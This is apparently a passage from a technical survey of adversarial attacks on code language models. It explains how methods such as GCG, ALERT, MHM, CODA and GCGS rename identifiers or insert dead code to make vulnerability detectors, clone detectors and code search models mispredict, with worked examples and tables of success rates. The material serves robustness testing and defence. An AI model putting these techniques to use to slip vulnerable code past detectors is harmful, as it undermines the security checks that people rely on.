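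During Srikant and colleagues' search, a position can hold a blend of names, such as 60% `result` and 40% `sum`. The model can process this blend, but it isn't valid source code, so the search must replace each blend with a real name to produce a test input.

SPACE, a training method from Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, never takes that last step. It adds a small vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the embeddings and looks for the one that raises the loss most within a fixed radius:

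$$\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \le \epsilon} \; J(\mathbf{E} + \boldsymbol{\delta}, y)$$

Here $\mathbf{E}$ stands for the embeddings of the whole program. SPACE starts with $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ at zero, takes several gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the radius after each one. It respects some of the rules of code by changing only identifiers and applying the same change to every occurrence of an identifier. Li and colleagues still call the results "virtual" examples because no source text produces them.

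Rounding a virtual example to the nearest real name can destroy its effect. In the toy detector, a step of length 1 from `count` in the direction of the gradient lands at about (0.86, 0.51), where the probability of the correct label is 0.49, so the prediction changes. The nearest name is `result`, at (1, 0), where the probability is 0.55 and the prediction is correct again. Yefet and colleagues considered taking a step in embedding space and then searching for nearby names, but chose one-hot vectors because these let them rank the real names directly.

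This matters much less for training, because the developer wants a more robust model and doesn't need the examples afterwards. SPACE raised CodeBERT's defect-detection accuracy from 62.08% to 66.01%. Li and colleagues also used real renamings to attack GraphCodeBERT, a version of CodeBERT that learns how data flows between variables. SPACE cut the success rate of the sampling method MHM from 55.17% to 44.32%, and that of Yang and colleagues' genetic search from 76.95% to 65.89%. Training on extra transformed programs cut the genetic search's success rate only to 75.91%. Virtual examples therefore gave more protection than real ones, although most of the genetic search's attacks still succeeded.

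### Greedy coordinate gradient

Research on large language models has returned to swapping discrete tokens. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) notes that attempts to optimise text through a continuous relaxation failed on BERT, a text model from 2018, and had only moderate success on smaller models. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2023, works with real tokens throughout. It is best known for finding a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a prompt, pushes a language model towards a particular response. Researchers have since used it against vulnerability detectors.

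Each round of GCG begins by computing the one-hot gradient at every position the tester may edit. It uses these gradients to shortlist the most promising replacements. It then draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each one to get its true loss, and starts the next round from the best one.

The gradient only has to put a good token somewhere on the shortlist, because GCG then chooses the token with the highest true loss. In the second toy case, a shortlist of `flag` and `sum` would have true losses of 0.6 and 1.2, so GCG would choose `sum`. DAMP also runs the model on its candidates, but it checks only whether the prediction has changed. Because GCG compares losses, it can build on a swap that brings the model closer to an error without causing one. This comparison requires a batch of forward passes in every round. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient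 Prediction* (2026) relies even more on the tolerance for rough gradients. It skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal state with a linear map.

Current code models make this harder because they split long identifiers into pieces. The tester has to choose a replacement for each piece, and the pieces together must form a legal name that nothing else in the function uses. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they attacked code search models, which rank code snippets by how similar their embeddings are to that of an English query. They renamed identifiers in irrelevant code to move it up the ranking. For the query "fastest way to load data", one version of the attack renamed the function `write_fits` to `preloadfastrab`, and another renamed it to `load_fast`.

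Wang and colleagues' method runs for five rounds and keeps the version with the highest measured similarity. On 1,000 pairs of queries and code, it raised similarity on the OASIS model by 18.7 points on a 100-point scale and took 47 minutes. DAMP raised it by 10.5 points and took 81 minutes. DAMP used OASIS's own gradients, while Wang and colleagues' method found names using the smaller CodeT5+ model and then tried them on OASIS. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt DAMP, which Yefet and colleagues designed for a different kind of task.

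Wang and colleagues do not rely on the gradient alone. Their score for a replacement has a second term, which rewards tokens that resemble words in the query. They removed each term in turn, choosing names on CodeT5+ and measuring the gain in similarity both there and on a much larger model, Nomic-embed-code:

| Version | Gain on CodeT5+ | Gain on Nomic-embed-code |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.9 | 39.3 |
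| Without the gradient | 30.9 | 35.4 |
| Without similarity to the query | 30.9 | 22.7 |

On CodeT5+, the model that supplied the gradients, the gradient and the word-matching rule contributed equally. On the larger model, removing the gradient lowered the score by four points, while removing the word-matching rule lowered it by nearly seventeen. The gradient also accounts for most of the method's computing time, and Wang and colleagues suggest that testers with limited resources use the version without it.

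## How do heuristic methods decide what to change?

A tester with score-based black-box access can edit the program, rerun the model and measure how far the probability of the correct label falls, but cannot compute a gradient. Heuristic methods use these drops in probability and rules of thumb about code to decide which sites to edit and in what order.

Many of them follow the same pattern. They mask each variable by renaming it to a meaningless placeholder, and they call the resulting fall in probability the variable's importance score. If $x_{\setminus v}$ is the program with every occurrence of the variable $v$ masked, the score is

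$$I(v) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus v})$$

On `countAbove`, with 60 candidate names for each variable, the whole search goes as follows:

1. Mask each of the five variables in turn and record its score.
2. Sort the variables from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Try all 60 names for the first variable. Stop if one of them changes the prediction. Otherwise keep the name that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability.
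4. With that renaming in place, do the same for the next variable, and continue until none are left.

This takes at most 305 queries, five for masking and 5 × 60 = 300 for trials, compared with 845 million for trying every combination. With ten variables, the maximum rises to 610 queries, while the number of combinations rises to about $7 \times 10^{17}$. The search is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

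Ranking the variables reduces the number of queries only when the search succeeds early. A search that fails tries every candidate name for every variable regardless of order, so the masking queries are wasted. WIR-Random, one of the simplest methods of this kind, ranks variables by masking and then tries random names. With 30 candidates per variable, it averaged 213 queries per program when Du and colleagues tested it.

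The importance score can also mislead, because it measures how much the model relies on the current name, not how much a new name could change the prediction. Masking an unused variable may change nothing, yet Yefet and colleagues made code2vec predict `escape` just by adding an unused variable with the right name. If `count` and `total` give the model the same clue, both score low, because masking one leaves the clue in the other.

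### A pair that greedy search misses

Suppose a detector correctly labels `countAbove` safe and assigns that label a probability of 0.90. The tester may rename `count` to `result` or `flag`, and `total` to `size` or `end`. The table shows the probability of the correct label for every combination.

| | Keep `total` | `total` to `size` | `total` to `end` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep `count` | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
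| `count` to `result` | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| `count` to `flag` | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

A greedy search that starts with `count` picks `result`, because 0.70 is lower than 0.85. It then picks `size` for `total`, reaches 0.62 and stops with the prediction unchanged. Starting with `total` ends with the same two names. Only `flag` with `end` changes the prediction, although these are the two weakest renamings on their own. Separately they lower the probability by 0.05 and 0.02, but together by 0.60.

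A beam search of width two would find this pair. The tester keeps both `result` and `flag` after the first step, then tries `size` and `end` with each. This takes six trials instead of four. It works here only because `count` has two candidates. With 60 candidates, `flag` would probably have dropped out of the beam.

### CodeAttack

Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, apply the masking pattern to models that generate code or text. Such a model has no single label whose probability could fall, so they add up the scores that it gives to the correct output tokens, $o_t$, and compare the total with the total after masking one input token, $o'_t$:

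$$I(x_i) = \sum_t o_t - \sum_t o'_t$$

They compute this for every token, including keywords and operators. `countAbove` has 58 tokens, so it would need 58 masking queries instead of five.

CodeAttack hides an influential token and has a separate copy of CodeBERT predict it. The 50 most likely predictions become candidate replacements, which tend to suit the surrounding code. CodeAttack then rejects candidates that replace an identifier or keyword with a different type of token, or that add or remove more than one operator. It works through the ranked tokens greedily until the quality of the target model's output has dropped far enough, changing at most 40% of the tokens.

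| Task | Target models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating C# to Java | CodeT5, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 89.3–98.0% | 21–37 |
| Repairing Java | CodeT5, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 99.4–99.5% | 25–31 |
| Summarising PHP | CodeT5, CodeBERT, RoBERTa | 82.8–88.3% | 183–315 |

These success rates are based on drops in output quality, a lenient test. On the repair task, the 99.4% success rate against CodeT5 corresponds to an average fall from 61.1 to 53.2 in CodeBLEU, a 100-point measure of code similarity. The query counts for translation and repair also look low for a method that starts by masking every token. Either the programs were very short or the counts exclude the masking queries.

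On the translation task, Jha and Reddy compared choosing tokens by rank with choosing them at random. The success rates were similar, but choosing by rank caused larger drops in quality and needed fewer queries.

CodeAttack's edits often break the program. It changes tokens one at a time, so it can rename one occurrence of a variable and leave the rest, or replace an operator. Three annotators judged only 60% of its Java outputs, 70% of the C# and 76% of the Python to be syntactically correct. Jha and Reddy accept this because they are studying how models process code as text. But a program that doesn't parse can't be used to show that a model treats equivalent programs differently, so CodeAttack's success rates are not comparable with those of methods that rename variables consistently.

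### BeamAttack

Masking measures importance afresh for each program. Du and colleagues looked for a general rule that would say in advance which names to try first. They used MHM and WIR-Random to attack CodeBERT, but allowed them to rename only identifiers that appeared in one kind of statement. These are MHM's success rates with up to three renamings:

| Where the names appear | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
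|---|---|---|---|
| `for` statements | 26.1% | 18.4% | 35.1% |
| `if` statements | 23.4% | 21.1% | 32.4% |
| `try` statements | 23.9% | 15.2% | 30.8% |
| Method name and parameters | 17.9% | 19.8% | 88.8% |
| `throw` statements | 13.4% | 7.4% | 27.1% |
| `return` statements | 11.3% | 10.6% | 29.8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that names inside `for` and `if` statements matter most. Their results support this for the two detection tasks, where names in `for` statements matter most for detecting clones and names in `if` statements matter most for detecting vulnerabilities. But for summarization, the method's name and parameters matter far more than anything else, probably because a good name already describes what the method does.

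Part of the pattern may reflect how many names each kind of statement contains. In clone detection, raising the limit from one renaming to three increased the success rate on `for` statements from 16.1% to 26.1%, but the rate on `return` statements rose only from 11.1% to 11.3%. A `return` statement often contains only one name, so there is nothing more to rename. The rows also cover different programs, since only 741 of the 4,000 clone-detection examples had a `for` statement to attack.

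BeamAttack, which Du and colleagues built on these results, sorts a program's identifiers into groups by statement type and starts with the most promising group for the task. For each program in the beam and each identifier in the group, it gets 30 candidate names from CodeBERT and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then keeps the best $k$ programs, old or new, and repeats. The beam width $k$ is 2 for clone detection, 3 for vulnerability detection and 5 for summarisation. When a group yields nothing more, the search moves to the next. At the end it revisits the names it has changed, because a candidate that was second best earlier may now be the best.

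BeamAttack would still miss the pair `flag` and `end`. Its beam keeps programs that differ in which variables were renamed, but for each variable in each program it keeps only the best new name, so it immediately drops `flag` in favor of `result`. The final pass doesn't find the pair either, because replacing only one of `result` and `size` raises the probability again.

The beam search also requires many queries. With two programs in the beam, five identifiers in each and 30 candidates per identifier, one round can take 300 queries, as many as the entire greedy search on `countAbove`.

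Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with ALERT, the method from Yang and colleagues, which begins with a greedy stage of its own. The targets were CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART (an encoder-decoder model like CodeT5), on three tasks with two datasets each. BeamAttack had the higher success rate in all 18 combinations. On average its rate was about 21% higher in relative terms, and it used 1,690 queries per program compared with ALERT's 1,920. The figures for CodeBERT show how much the results vary:

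| Task and dataset | BeamAttack | Queries | ALERT | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, BigCloneBench | 22.4% | 1,993 | 14.5% | 2,264 |
| Clones, Google Code Jam | 11.8% | 4,702 | 6.9% | 4,009 |
| Vulnerabilities, OWASP | 5.0% | 1,957 | 4.2% | 2,719 |
| Vulnerabilities, Juliet | 0.17% | 1,176 | 0.14% | 1,872 |
| Summaries, CodeSearchNet | 51.5% | 372 | 48.6% | 566 |
| Summaries, TL-CodeSum | 44.2% | 602 | 31.9% | 517 |

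One OWASP function shows where the ordering helps. It reads a value from a browser cookie and uses it unchecked in a file path. BeamAttack started with the names in the function's `if` statements, including `cookies`, `param` and `bar`, and changed the model's prediction with renamings such as `cookies` to `Cooks` and `bar` to `ban`. ALERT used queries on names such as `response` and `fos`, and never renamed `cookies`.

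### Borrowing from other programs

Yefet and colleagues compared DAMP with a word-frequency baseline that used names common under another label. Other methods extend this idea to whole code fragments and structures. DIP (Na, Choi and Lee, 2023) inserts code fragments as dead code, so it needs a pool of programs to take them from.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) introduced CODA, which makes the whole program more like examples of a different class. CODA first finds the class to which the target model assigns the second-highest probability. It then samples 256 programs of that class that the model classifies correctly from the training data, and keeps the 64 most similar to the program under test as reference programs. CODA ignores identifiers when it measures similarity, so the comparison depends mainly on structure.

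CODA then edits the program in two stages:

- **Structure.** It has 20 rules for rewriting loops, branches, arithmetic and constants, and it applies each in proportion to what the reference programs do. If they contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, it converts each `for` loop in the program with a probability of 0.75. It generates 64 versions this way and keeps the one closest to the references.
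- **Names.** It replaces identifiers with names from the reference programs, starting with the pairs closest in meaning, and runs the target model after each replacement to see whether the prediction has changed.

In one example, CodeBERT correctly classified a C function as a sorting routine with 96.5% confidence. CODA then changed the function's `for` loops to `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, to match a reference program that checked for palindromes. CodeBERT classified the changed function as a palindrome checker with 90.9% confidence.

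CODA makes few queries because the references guide its search instead of the target model's scores. In a task with two labels, the second most likely class is always the other one, so CODA could work with label-only access. However, it needs labelled training data and the target model's predictions on that data, which an outsider may not have.

Tian and colleagues tested CODA on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 across five classification tasks. Its average success rates on the three models were 73.0%, 73.6% and 71.0%, while ALERT's were between 38% and 47%. CODA used 70% to 79% fewer queries than ALERT and 34% to 66% fewer than CARROT, a hill-climbing method that renames identifiers and inserts dead code, but the paper doesn't give absolute query counts. For 31% of the programs, CODA was the only one of the three methods that succeeded. ALERT doesn't use the training data in this way or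 rewrite structure, so the comparison doesn't show which of these two differences matters more.

GraphCodeAttack does without labels. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, start with a collection of unlabelled programs, run the target model on each, and look for fragments of syntax tree that go with one prediction more than the other. For a pattern $P$ and two predicted classes, 0 and 1, the quality of the pattern is

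$$q(P) = -\left( n_0^{\text{without}} \, n_1^{\text{without}} + n_0^{\text{with}} \, n_1^{\text{with}} \right)$$

where $n_0^{\text{with}}$ is the number of programs in class 0 that contain the pattern, and so on. Suppose the model labels 100 programs safe and 100 vulnerable. A pattern that appears in half of each group tells the classes apart no better than chance and scores −5,000. One that appears in 10 of the safe programs and 80 of the vulnerable ones scores −(90 × 20 + 10 × 80) = −2,600. A pattern in every vulnerable program and no safe one scores 0, the maximum.

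GraphCodeAttack scores the importance of each statement in a program by deleting it and measuring how much the target model's confidence falls. It then inserts a pattern next to the most important statement. To choose the pattern, it uses a decision tree trained to predict the target model's output from the patterns a program contains. The tree picks the pattern most likely to change that output, so the method can rank hundreds of patterns without querying the target model about each one.

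A pattern is only a skeleton, such as an `if` statement with an unknown condition and body. A separate version of CodeBERT fills in the blanks, and GraphCodeAttack makes sure that the result can never run. In `countAbove` it might add

```java
if (false && (limit > total)) { count = 0; }
```

The condition is always false, so the function's behaviour stays the same. A parser rejects insertions with syntax errors. The search adds more patterns until the prediction changes or the budget runs out.

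Nguyen et al. and Tian et al. report the same accuracy for their CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT targets on three tasks, and their results for ALERT agree to within about two points, so their success rates are fairly directly comparable. In the authorship task, the model predicts which of 66 programmers wrote a Python file.

| Task | Target | CODA | GraphCodeAttack | ALERT (Tian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
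| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 89.6% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 94.7% | 79.9% | 77.0% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 44.7% | 40.1% | 27.8% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 27.4% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Authorship | CodeBERT | 79.1% | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| Authorship | GraphCodeBERT | 92.0% | 84.1% | 61.5% |

CODA comes first in every row, which suggests that labelled references are useful when available. Nguyen and colleagues report a budget of 2,000 steps and 100 seconds per program instead of an average number of queries, so the table can't show which method needs fewer queries. GraphCodeAttack also makes large edits to short programs. Against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, it inserted an average of 56 tokens, or 57% of the original program, while ALERT changed 13% of the tokens.

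### Measuring single renamings first

The greedy search on `countAbove` measures names for the second variable only after renaming the first. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order with an algorithm called Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS). The Cayley graph here is a tree of all possible sequences of edits, in which each branch adds one edit.

GCGS first tries a random sample of single renamings on the original program and records the model's confidence after each. If none changes the prediction, it combines them, starting with the renaming that left the lowest confidence and adding the next lowest each time. It skips any renaming that conflicts with an earlier one and runs the model after each addition. If this fails, it samples more single renamings and tries again, until it reaches a query limit. If it measured all 300 single renamings of `countAbove`, combining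 them would take at most five more queries, because each variable can change only once. The total would be at most 305, the same as for masking and greedy replacement. But GCGS can sample fewer than 300, and it needs no masking, because the trials show which variables matter.

The method depends on a property that Štorek and colleagues call monotonicity. If two renamings $g_i$ and $g_j$ each lower the model's confidence $\alpha$ in a program $c$, applying both should lower it at least as far as the stronger one does alone:

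$$\alpha(g_i \cdot g_j(c)) \le \min\left(\alpha(g_i(c)), \alpha(g_j(c))\right)$$

They tested this on pairs of renamings with open code-generating models and two datasets, and found that combining renamings lowers confidence further on average ($p < 1.7 \times 10^{-10}$), although individual pairs can be exceptions. Monotonicity makes it reasonable to keep adding edits, but even if it held for every pair, it wouldn't guarantee that the best combination consists of the best single edits. In the table of renamings for `count` and `total`, every pair satisfies the inequality, yet GCGS would combine `result` with `size` and miss the better pair, `flag` with `end`.

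Štorek and colleagues measured what the combining stage adds by comparing GCGS with a version that tried only single renamings. They attacked six open models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, by renaming identifiers in the code that accompanied each task. Single renamings succeeded on 43.5% to 93.7% of the tasks the models had originally solved. The full search raised these rates by 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points, so most of the successes didn't need a combination.

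The classification experiments compared GCGS with established methods, including WIR-Random and ALERT. The defect-detection data are the Devign functions. CodeT5+ is a successor to CodeT5.

| Task and target | GCGS | Queries | WIR-Random | Queries | ALERT | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 93.2% | 259 | 64.8% | 145 | 62.4% | 732 |
| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 229 | 78.8% | 125 | 76.9% | 468 |
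| Defects, CodeT5+ | 97.8% | 177 | 74.4% | 134 | 62.2% | 784 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 72.3% | 1,032 | 24.8% | 236 | 19.3% | 2,125 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 64.0% | 1,150 | 30.4% | 224 | 21.0% | 2,083 |
| Clones, CodeT5+ | 65.3% | 1,078 | 31.8% | 224 | 25.4% | 2,008 |

GCGS succeeded more often and made fewer queries than ALERT in every row. Its lead over WIR-Random is harder to judge, because WIR-Random stops after one pass through the variables while GCGS keeps sampling. In clone detection GCGS made four to five times as many queries as WIR-Random, which might have closed some of the gap if it had made as many. The results may also depend on where the names come from, since GCGS takes them from the task's training set and ALERT uses only names that suit the context.

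Štorek and colleagues also describe a warm-up that uses a small set of similar programs to learn which replacement names tend to lower confidence. On defect detection with CodeT5+, this raised the success rate to 99.9% and cut the average number of queries per program from 177 to 46. The warm-up itself took about 1.7 million queries, so it reduces the total only after roughly 12,700 programs, several times the size of the Devign test set. For clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, where it saved 605 queries per program, about 1,600 programs are enough. A tester can run the warm-up on a surrogate model, so its queries need not count against a limit on queries to the target.

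## How do sampling and evolutionary search explore combinations of edits?

The greedy search on `countAbove` got stuck after renaming `count` to `result` and `total` to `size`. The correct label still had a probability of 0.62, and changing either name alone would have raised it. This program is a local optimum, better than every program one edit away but not the best available. The pair `flag` and `end` lowers the probability to 0.30, but a search that changes one name at a time has to go through a worse program to reach it. Sampling methods do this by accepting some worse programs at random. Evolutionary methods keep several programs at once, so one that isn't currently the best can still be edited into a better one.

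### Accepting a worse program at random

MHM, the sampling method in several of the earlier comparisons, is short for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, built it on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a general technique for exploring a large set through small random moves. In each round MHM picks one identifier at random, picks a new name for it at random and runs the target model on the renamed program. If $x$ is the current program and $x'$ the renamed one, MHM accepts the renaming with probability

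$$\alpha = \min\left\{1, \; \frac{1 - p(y \mid x')}{1 - p(y \mid x)}\right\}$$

The full Metropolis-Hastings rule also compares the probability of proposing a renaming with that of proposing its reverse. Zhang and colleagues treat the two probabilities as equal, so they cancel.

A renaming that lowers the probability of the correct label makes the fraction greater than 1, and MHM always accepts it. For any other renaming, MHM draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if the number is below the fraction. In the stuck program, the denominator is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. With the names from the earlier example, MHM could propose four changes:

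| Proposed change | New probability of correct label | Fraction | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `size` to `end` | 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 92% |
| `size` back to `total` | 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.38 | 79% |
| `result` to `flag` | 0.72 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 74% |
| `result` back to `count` | 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.38 | 66% |

Suppose MHM proposes changing `result` back to `count` and draws 0.81. This is above 0.66, so it rejects the change. In the next round it proposes `flag` and draws 0.41. This is below 0.74, so it accepts the change, even though the probability of the correct label rises from 0.62 to 0.72. If it then proposes changing `size` to `end`, the fraction is 0.70 / 0.28 = 2.5, so MHM is certain to accept the change, and the prediction changes.

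The rule accepts even the worst of the four changes two times in three, so MHM drifts at random as much as it improves. Over a long run, it spends time on each program in proportion to $1 - p(y \mid x)$. In the example with nine combinations of names, this means 27% of its time on `flag` with `end`, compared with 11% for a search that picks combinations at random. With 60 candidates for each of five variables, any particular renaming is proposed only once in 300 rounds on average.

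MHM was still effective against the models of 2020. Zhang and colleagues used Open Judge, a collection of C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems, and trained two models to recognise which problem a program solves. They then attacked 1,000 correctly classified programs for each model. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of programs against an LSTM, which reads a program as a sequence of tokens, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads its syntax tree. ASTNN was more accurate on unmodified code, at 98.2% compared with 92.9%, so higher accuracy did not mean greater robustness here. One successful edit renamed `sushu`, the Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters, to `maxindex`.

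Zhang and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm designed for English text. It misled the LSTM on 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of the resulting programs were valid code, so the true success rate was 10.3%. The algorithm swapped words without regard for syntax, so this result isn't evidence against genetic search itself. Later methods kept MHM's renaming but changed how it proposes names. CARROT, for example, adds gradients to this kind of search.

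### Crossover, mutation and selection

A genetic algorithm works on a population of programs. For `countAbove`, it can encode each program as a list of five names, one per variable. The list is called a chromosome, and each name in it is called a gene. For example, (`values`, `limit`, `result`, `total`, `i`) encodes the version that renames only `count`. A program's fitness is the drop in the probability of the correct label, which is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for this version.

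In each generation, the algorithm makes new lists by crossover and mutation. Crossover joins the beginning of one list to the end of another. For example, joining the first three names of the list above to the last two of (`values`, `limit`, `count`, `size`, `i`) gives (`values`, `limit`, `result`, `size`, `i`), which has both renamings. Mutation replaces one name with a random candidate. Selection then keeps only the fittest programs, old or new.

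Here is a run with room for only two programs, using the same probabilities as before:

| Generation | New program | Made by | Fitness | Population after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | `result` alone (0.20), `size` alone (0.15) |
| 1 | `result`, `size` | Crossover | 0.28 | `result`, `size` (0.28); `result` alone (0.20) |
| 2 | `result`, `end` | Mutation | 0.25 | `result`, `size` (0.28); `result`, `end` (0.25) |
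| 3 | `flag`, `end` | Mutation | 0.60 | Success |

The program with `result` and `end` is worse than the best one so far, so a greedy search would have dropped it. It survives because the population has room for a second program, and one more mutation reaches the pair that works. This depends partly on chance. If generation 2 had produced `flag` with `size`, that program would not have survived, because its fitness of 0.18 would have been too low.

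Every new program requires one query, so the total is the number of new programs per generation multiplied by the number of generations. Creating 20 new programs in each of 50 generations takes 1,000 queries, more than three times the maximum of 305 queries for the greedy search on `countAbove`.

### ALERT

To limit this computation, Yang and colleagues designed ALERT to run a greedy search first and a genetic algorithm only if the greedy search fails. Both stages choose from the same list of natural-looking names.

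To make the list, ALERT first splits a name into the pieces the model reads, so that `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. It then uses the pre-trained version of the target model, CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, to predict pieces that would fit the surrounding code. It keeps the 30 candidates whose embeddings in that context are most similar to the original's. It does this for every occurrence of the variable, merges the lists and removes duplicates, keywords and illegal names. In one C function, ALERT changed the prediction by renaming `buffer` to `queue`, whereas MHM had renamed it to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`.

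ALERT's greedy stage masks variables to rank them, as other heuristic methods do, but it masks each occurrence separately and adds up the scores. A variable that appears often can therefore rank high even if no single occurrence matters much. The five variables in `countAbove` occur 14 times, so ranking them takes 14 masking queries instead of five. Trying the names takes up to 14 × 30 = 420 more queries, or fewer once ALERT removes duplicates.

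If no renaming has changed the prediction by then, the genetic stage starts with one program per variable, each containing only the best replacement the greedy stage found for that variable. Every generation adds 64 new programs, with a 70% chance of crossover and a 30% chance of mutation for each. Selection then cuts the population back to the number of variables, so only five of 69 programs survive for `countAbove`. This keeps the search close to the best programs it already has. The stage runs for five generations per variable, with a minimum of ten, so `countAbove` could need another 25 × 64 = 1,600 queries.

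Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with its greedy stage alone and with a version of MHM that used ALERT's natural names:

| Task | Target | MHM, natural names | Greedy stage alone | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | CodeBERT | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
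| Vulnerability prediction | GraphCodeBERT | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

Most of ALERT's success comes from the greedy stage. Adding the genetic stage raised the success rate by one to six points in five of the six rows and by nearly 15 in the other. The authorship figures are rough, since the test set has only 132 files and 5.5 points is about six of them. The greedy stage alone used 83% fewer queries than MHM, and the full method used 50% fewer, so adding the genetic stage nearly tripled the number of queries ALERT used.

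Four programmers also rated 100 short C functions that all three methods had attacked successfully, on a scale where 5 means that the new name looks natural and keeps the original meaning. ALERT averaged 3.95, and the original MHM averaged about 2 (the paper gives 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another). MHM with ALERT's names scored only slightly below ALERT, which suggests that the names affected how natural the programs looked much more than the search strategy did.

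Both groups used their test inputs for training, and their results show that it matters how the retrained models are checked. After fine-tuning on ALERT's examples, CodeBERT correctly classified 87.59% of the test inputs found by successful attacks before this extra training, and GraphCodeBERT 92.32%. Zhang and colleagues instead ran MHM again on their retrained models, and it still succeeded on 46.4% of programs against the LSTM and 54.7% against ASTNN.

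### Fitness with several goals

ALERT's fitness depends only on the target model's probability. A tester may also want a small edit, or one that keeps the names close in meaning, and combining these goals into a single score would require a weight for each. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, avoids weights by checking whether one program dominates another, meaning that the first is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

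A search on `countAbove` might have two goals, a low probability for the correct label and few changed tokens. Renaming `total` to `size` changes two tokens and leaves a probability of 0.75, while renaming `count` to `result` changes three and leaves 0.70. Each is better on one goal, so neither dominates the other and NSGA-II ranks them equally. Renaming `count` to `flag` changes three tokens and leaves 0.85, so both of the others dominate it, and it survives only if the population has room. This comparison treats the goals as equals, but *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023), a paper on attacking image models, points out that it can reflect the attacker's preferences instead.

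*Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies NSGA-II to code in a method called MOAA. The method searches for edits that mislead the model, keep the code close to its original meaning and change few tokens. CodeT5 supplies names that fit the context. The search produces a set of test inputs with different trade-offs among these three objectives, from which the tester can choose.

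| Task and target | ALERT | Queries | MOAA | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 51.6% | 644 | 52.6% | 648 |
| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 70.5% | 601 | 92.7% | 145 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | 63.0% | 468 | 75.5% | 111 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 28.9% | 2,157 | 27.5% | 887 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 7.8% | 1,128 | 25.5% | 1,464 |
| Clones, CodeT5 | 21.5% | 873 | 20.6% | 590 |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 41.7% | 2,293 | 55.7% | 380 |

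MOAA has the higher success rate in five of the seven rows, by a wide margin against GraphCodeBERT. It's not obvious why extra goals should help mislead a model. The names from CodeT5 may be better, or the more varied population may avoid local optima, but the comparison changes both at once. The query counts include only successful attacks, and only the queries up to the first success. They leave out failed searches, which use their whole budget, and the queries MOAA uses to fill out its set of trade-offs.

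On average, MOAA's edits were no smaller than ALERT's, and its test inputs were no closer in meaning to the original code. On defect detection with CodeBERT, MOAA changed 10.3% of the tokens and ALERT 9.7%, and their average scores for change in meaning were 1.77 and 1.09. Zhou and colleagues explain that the averages include extreme inputs in each set, which mislead the model strongly at the expense of the other goals, and that the best inputs beat the older methods. The benefit therefore depends on which inputs the tester picks from the set.

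### Evolving sequences of transformations

A chromosome can also be a sequence of transformations to a program's syntax tree, as in a genetic algorithm by Applis and colleagues that Asgari and colleagues describe. For `countAbove`, one sequence might add an unused variable, wrap an expression in an `if (true)` statement and move a block of code into a new function. Crossover joins part of one sequence to part of another. The order can matter, because a later transformation may act on code that an earlier one added. Applis and colleagues tested the function names that code2vec predicts, using the fall in F1 score as the fitness. If the tester measures F1 over many programs, the search finds a single sequence that lowers the model's overall score, which may be more useful to a developer than a separate set of edits for each function.

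Ferretti and Saletta evolved the inserted code itself, using grammatical evolution. In this technique the chromosome is a list of numbers, and each number selects an option from a grammar. A toy grammar for dead code in `countAbove` could have these rules:

| Part | Option 0 | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | `if (false) { STATEMENT }` | `if (limit != limit) { STATEMENT }` | |
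| Statement | `VARIABLE = 0;` | `VARIABLE++;` | `VARIABLE = limit;` |
| Variable | `count` | `total` | |

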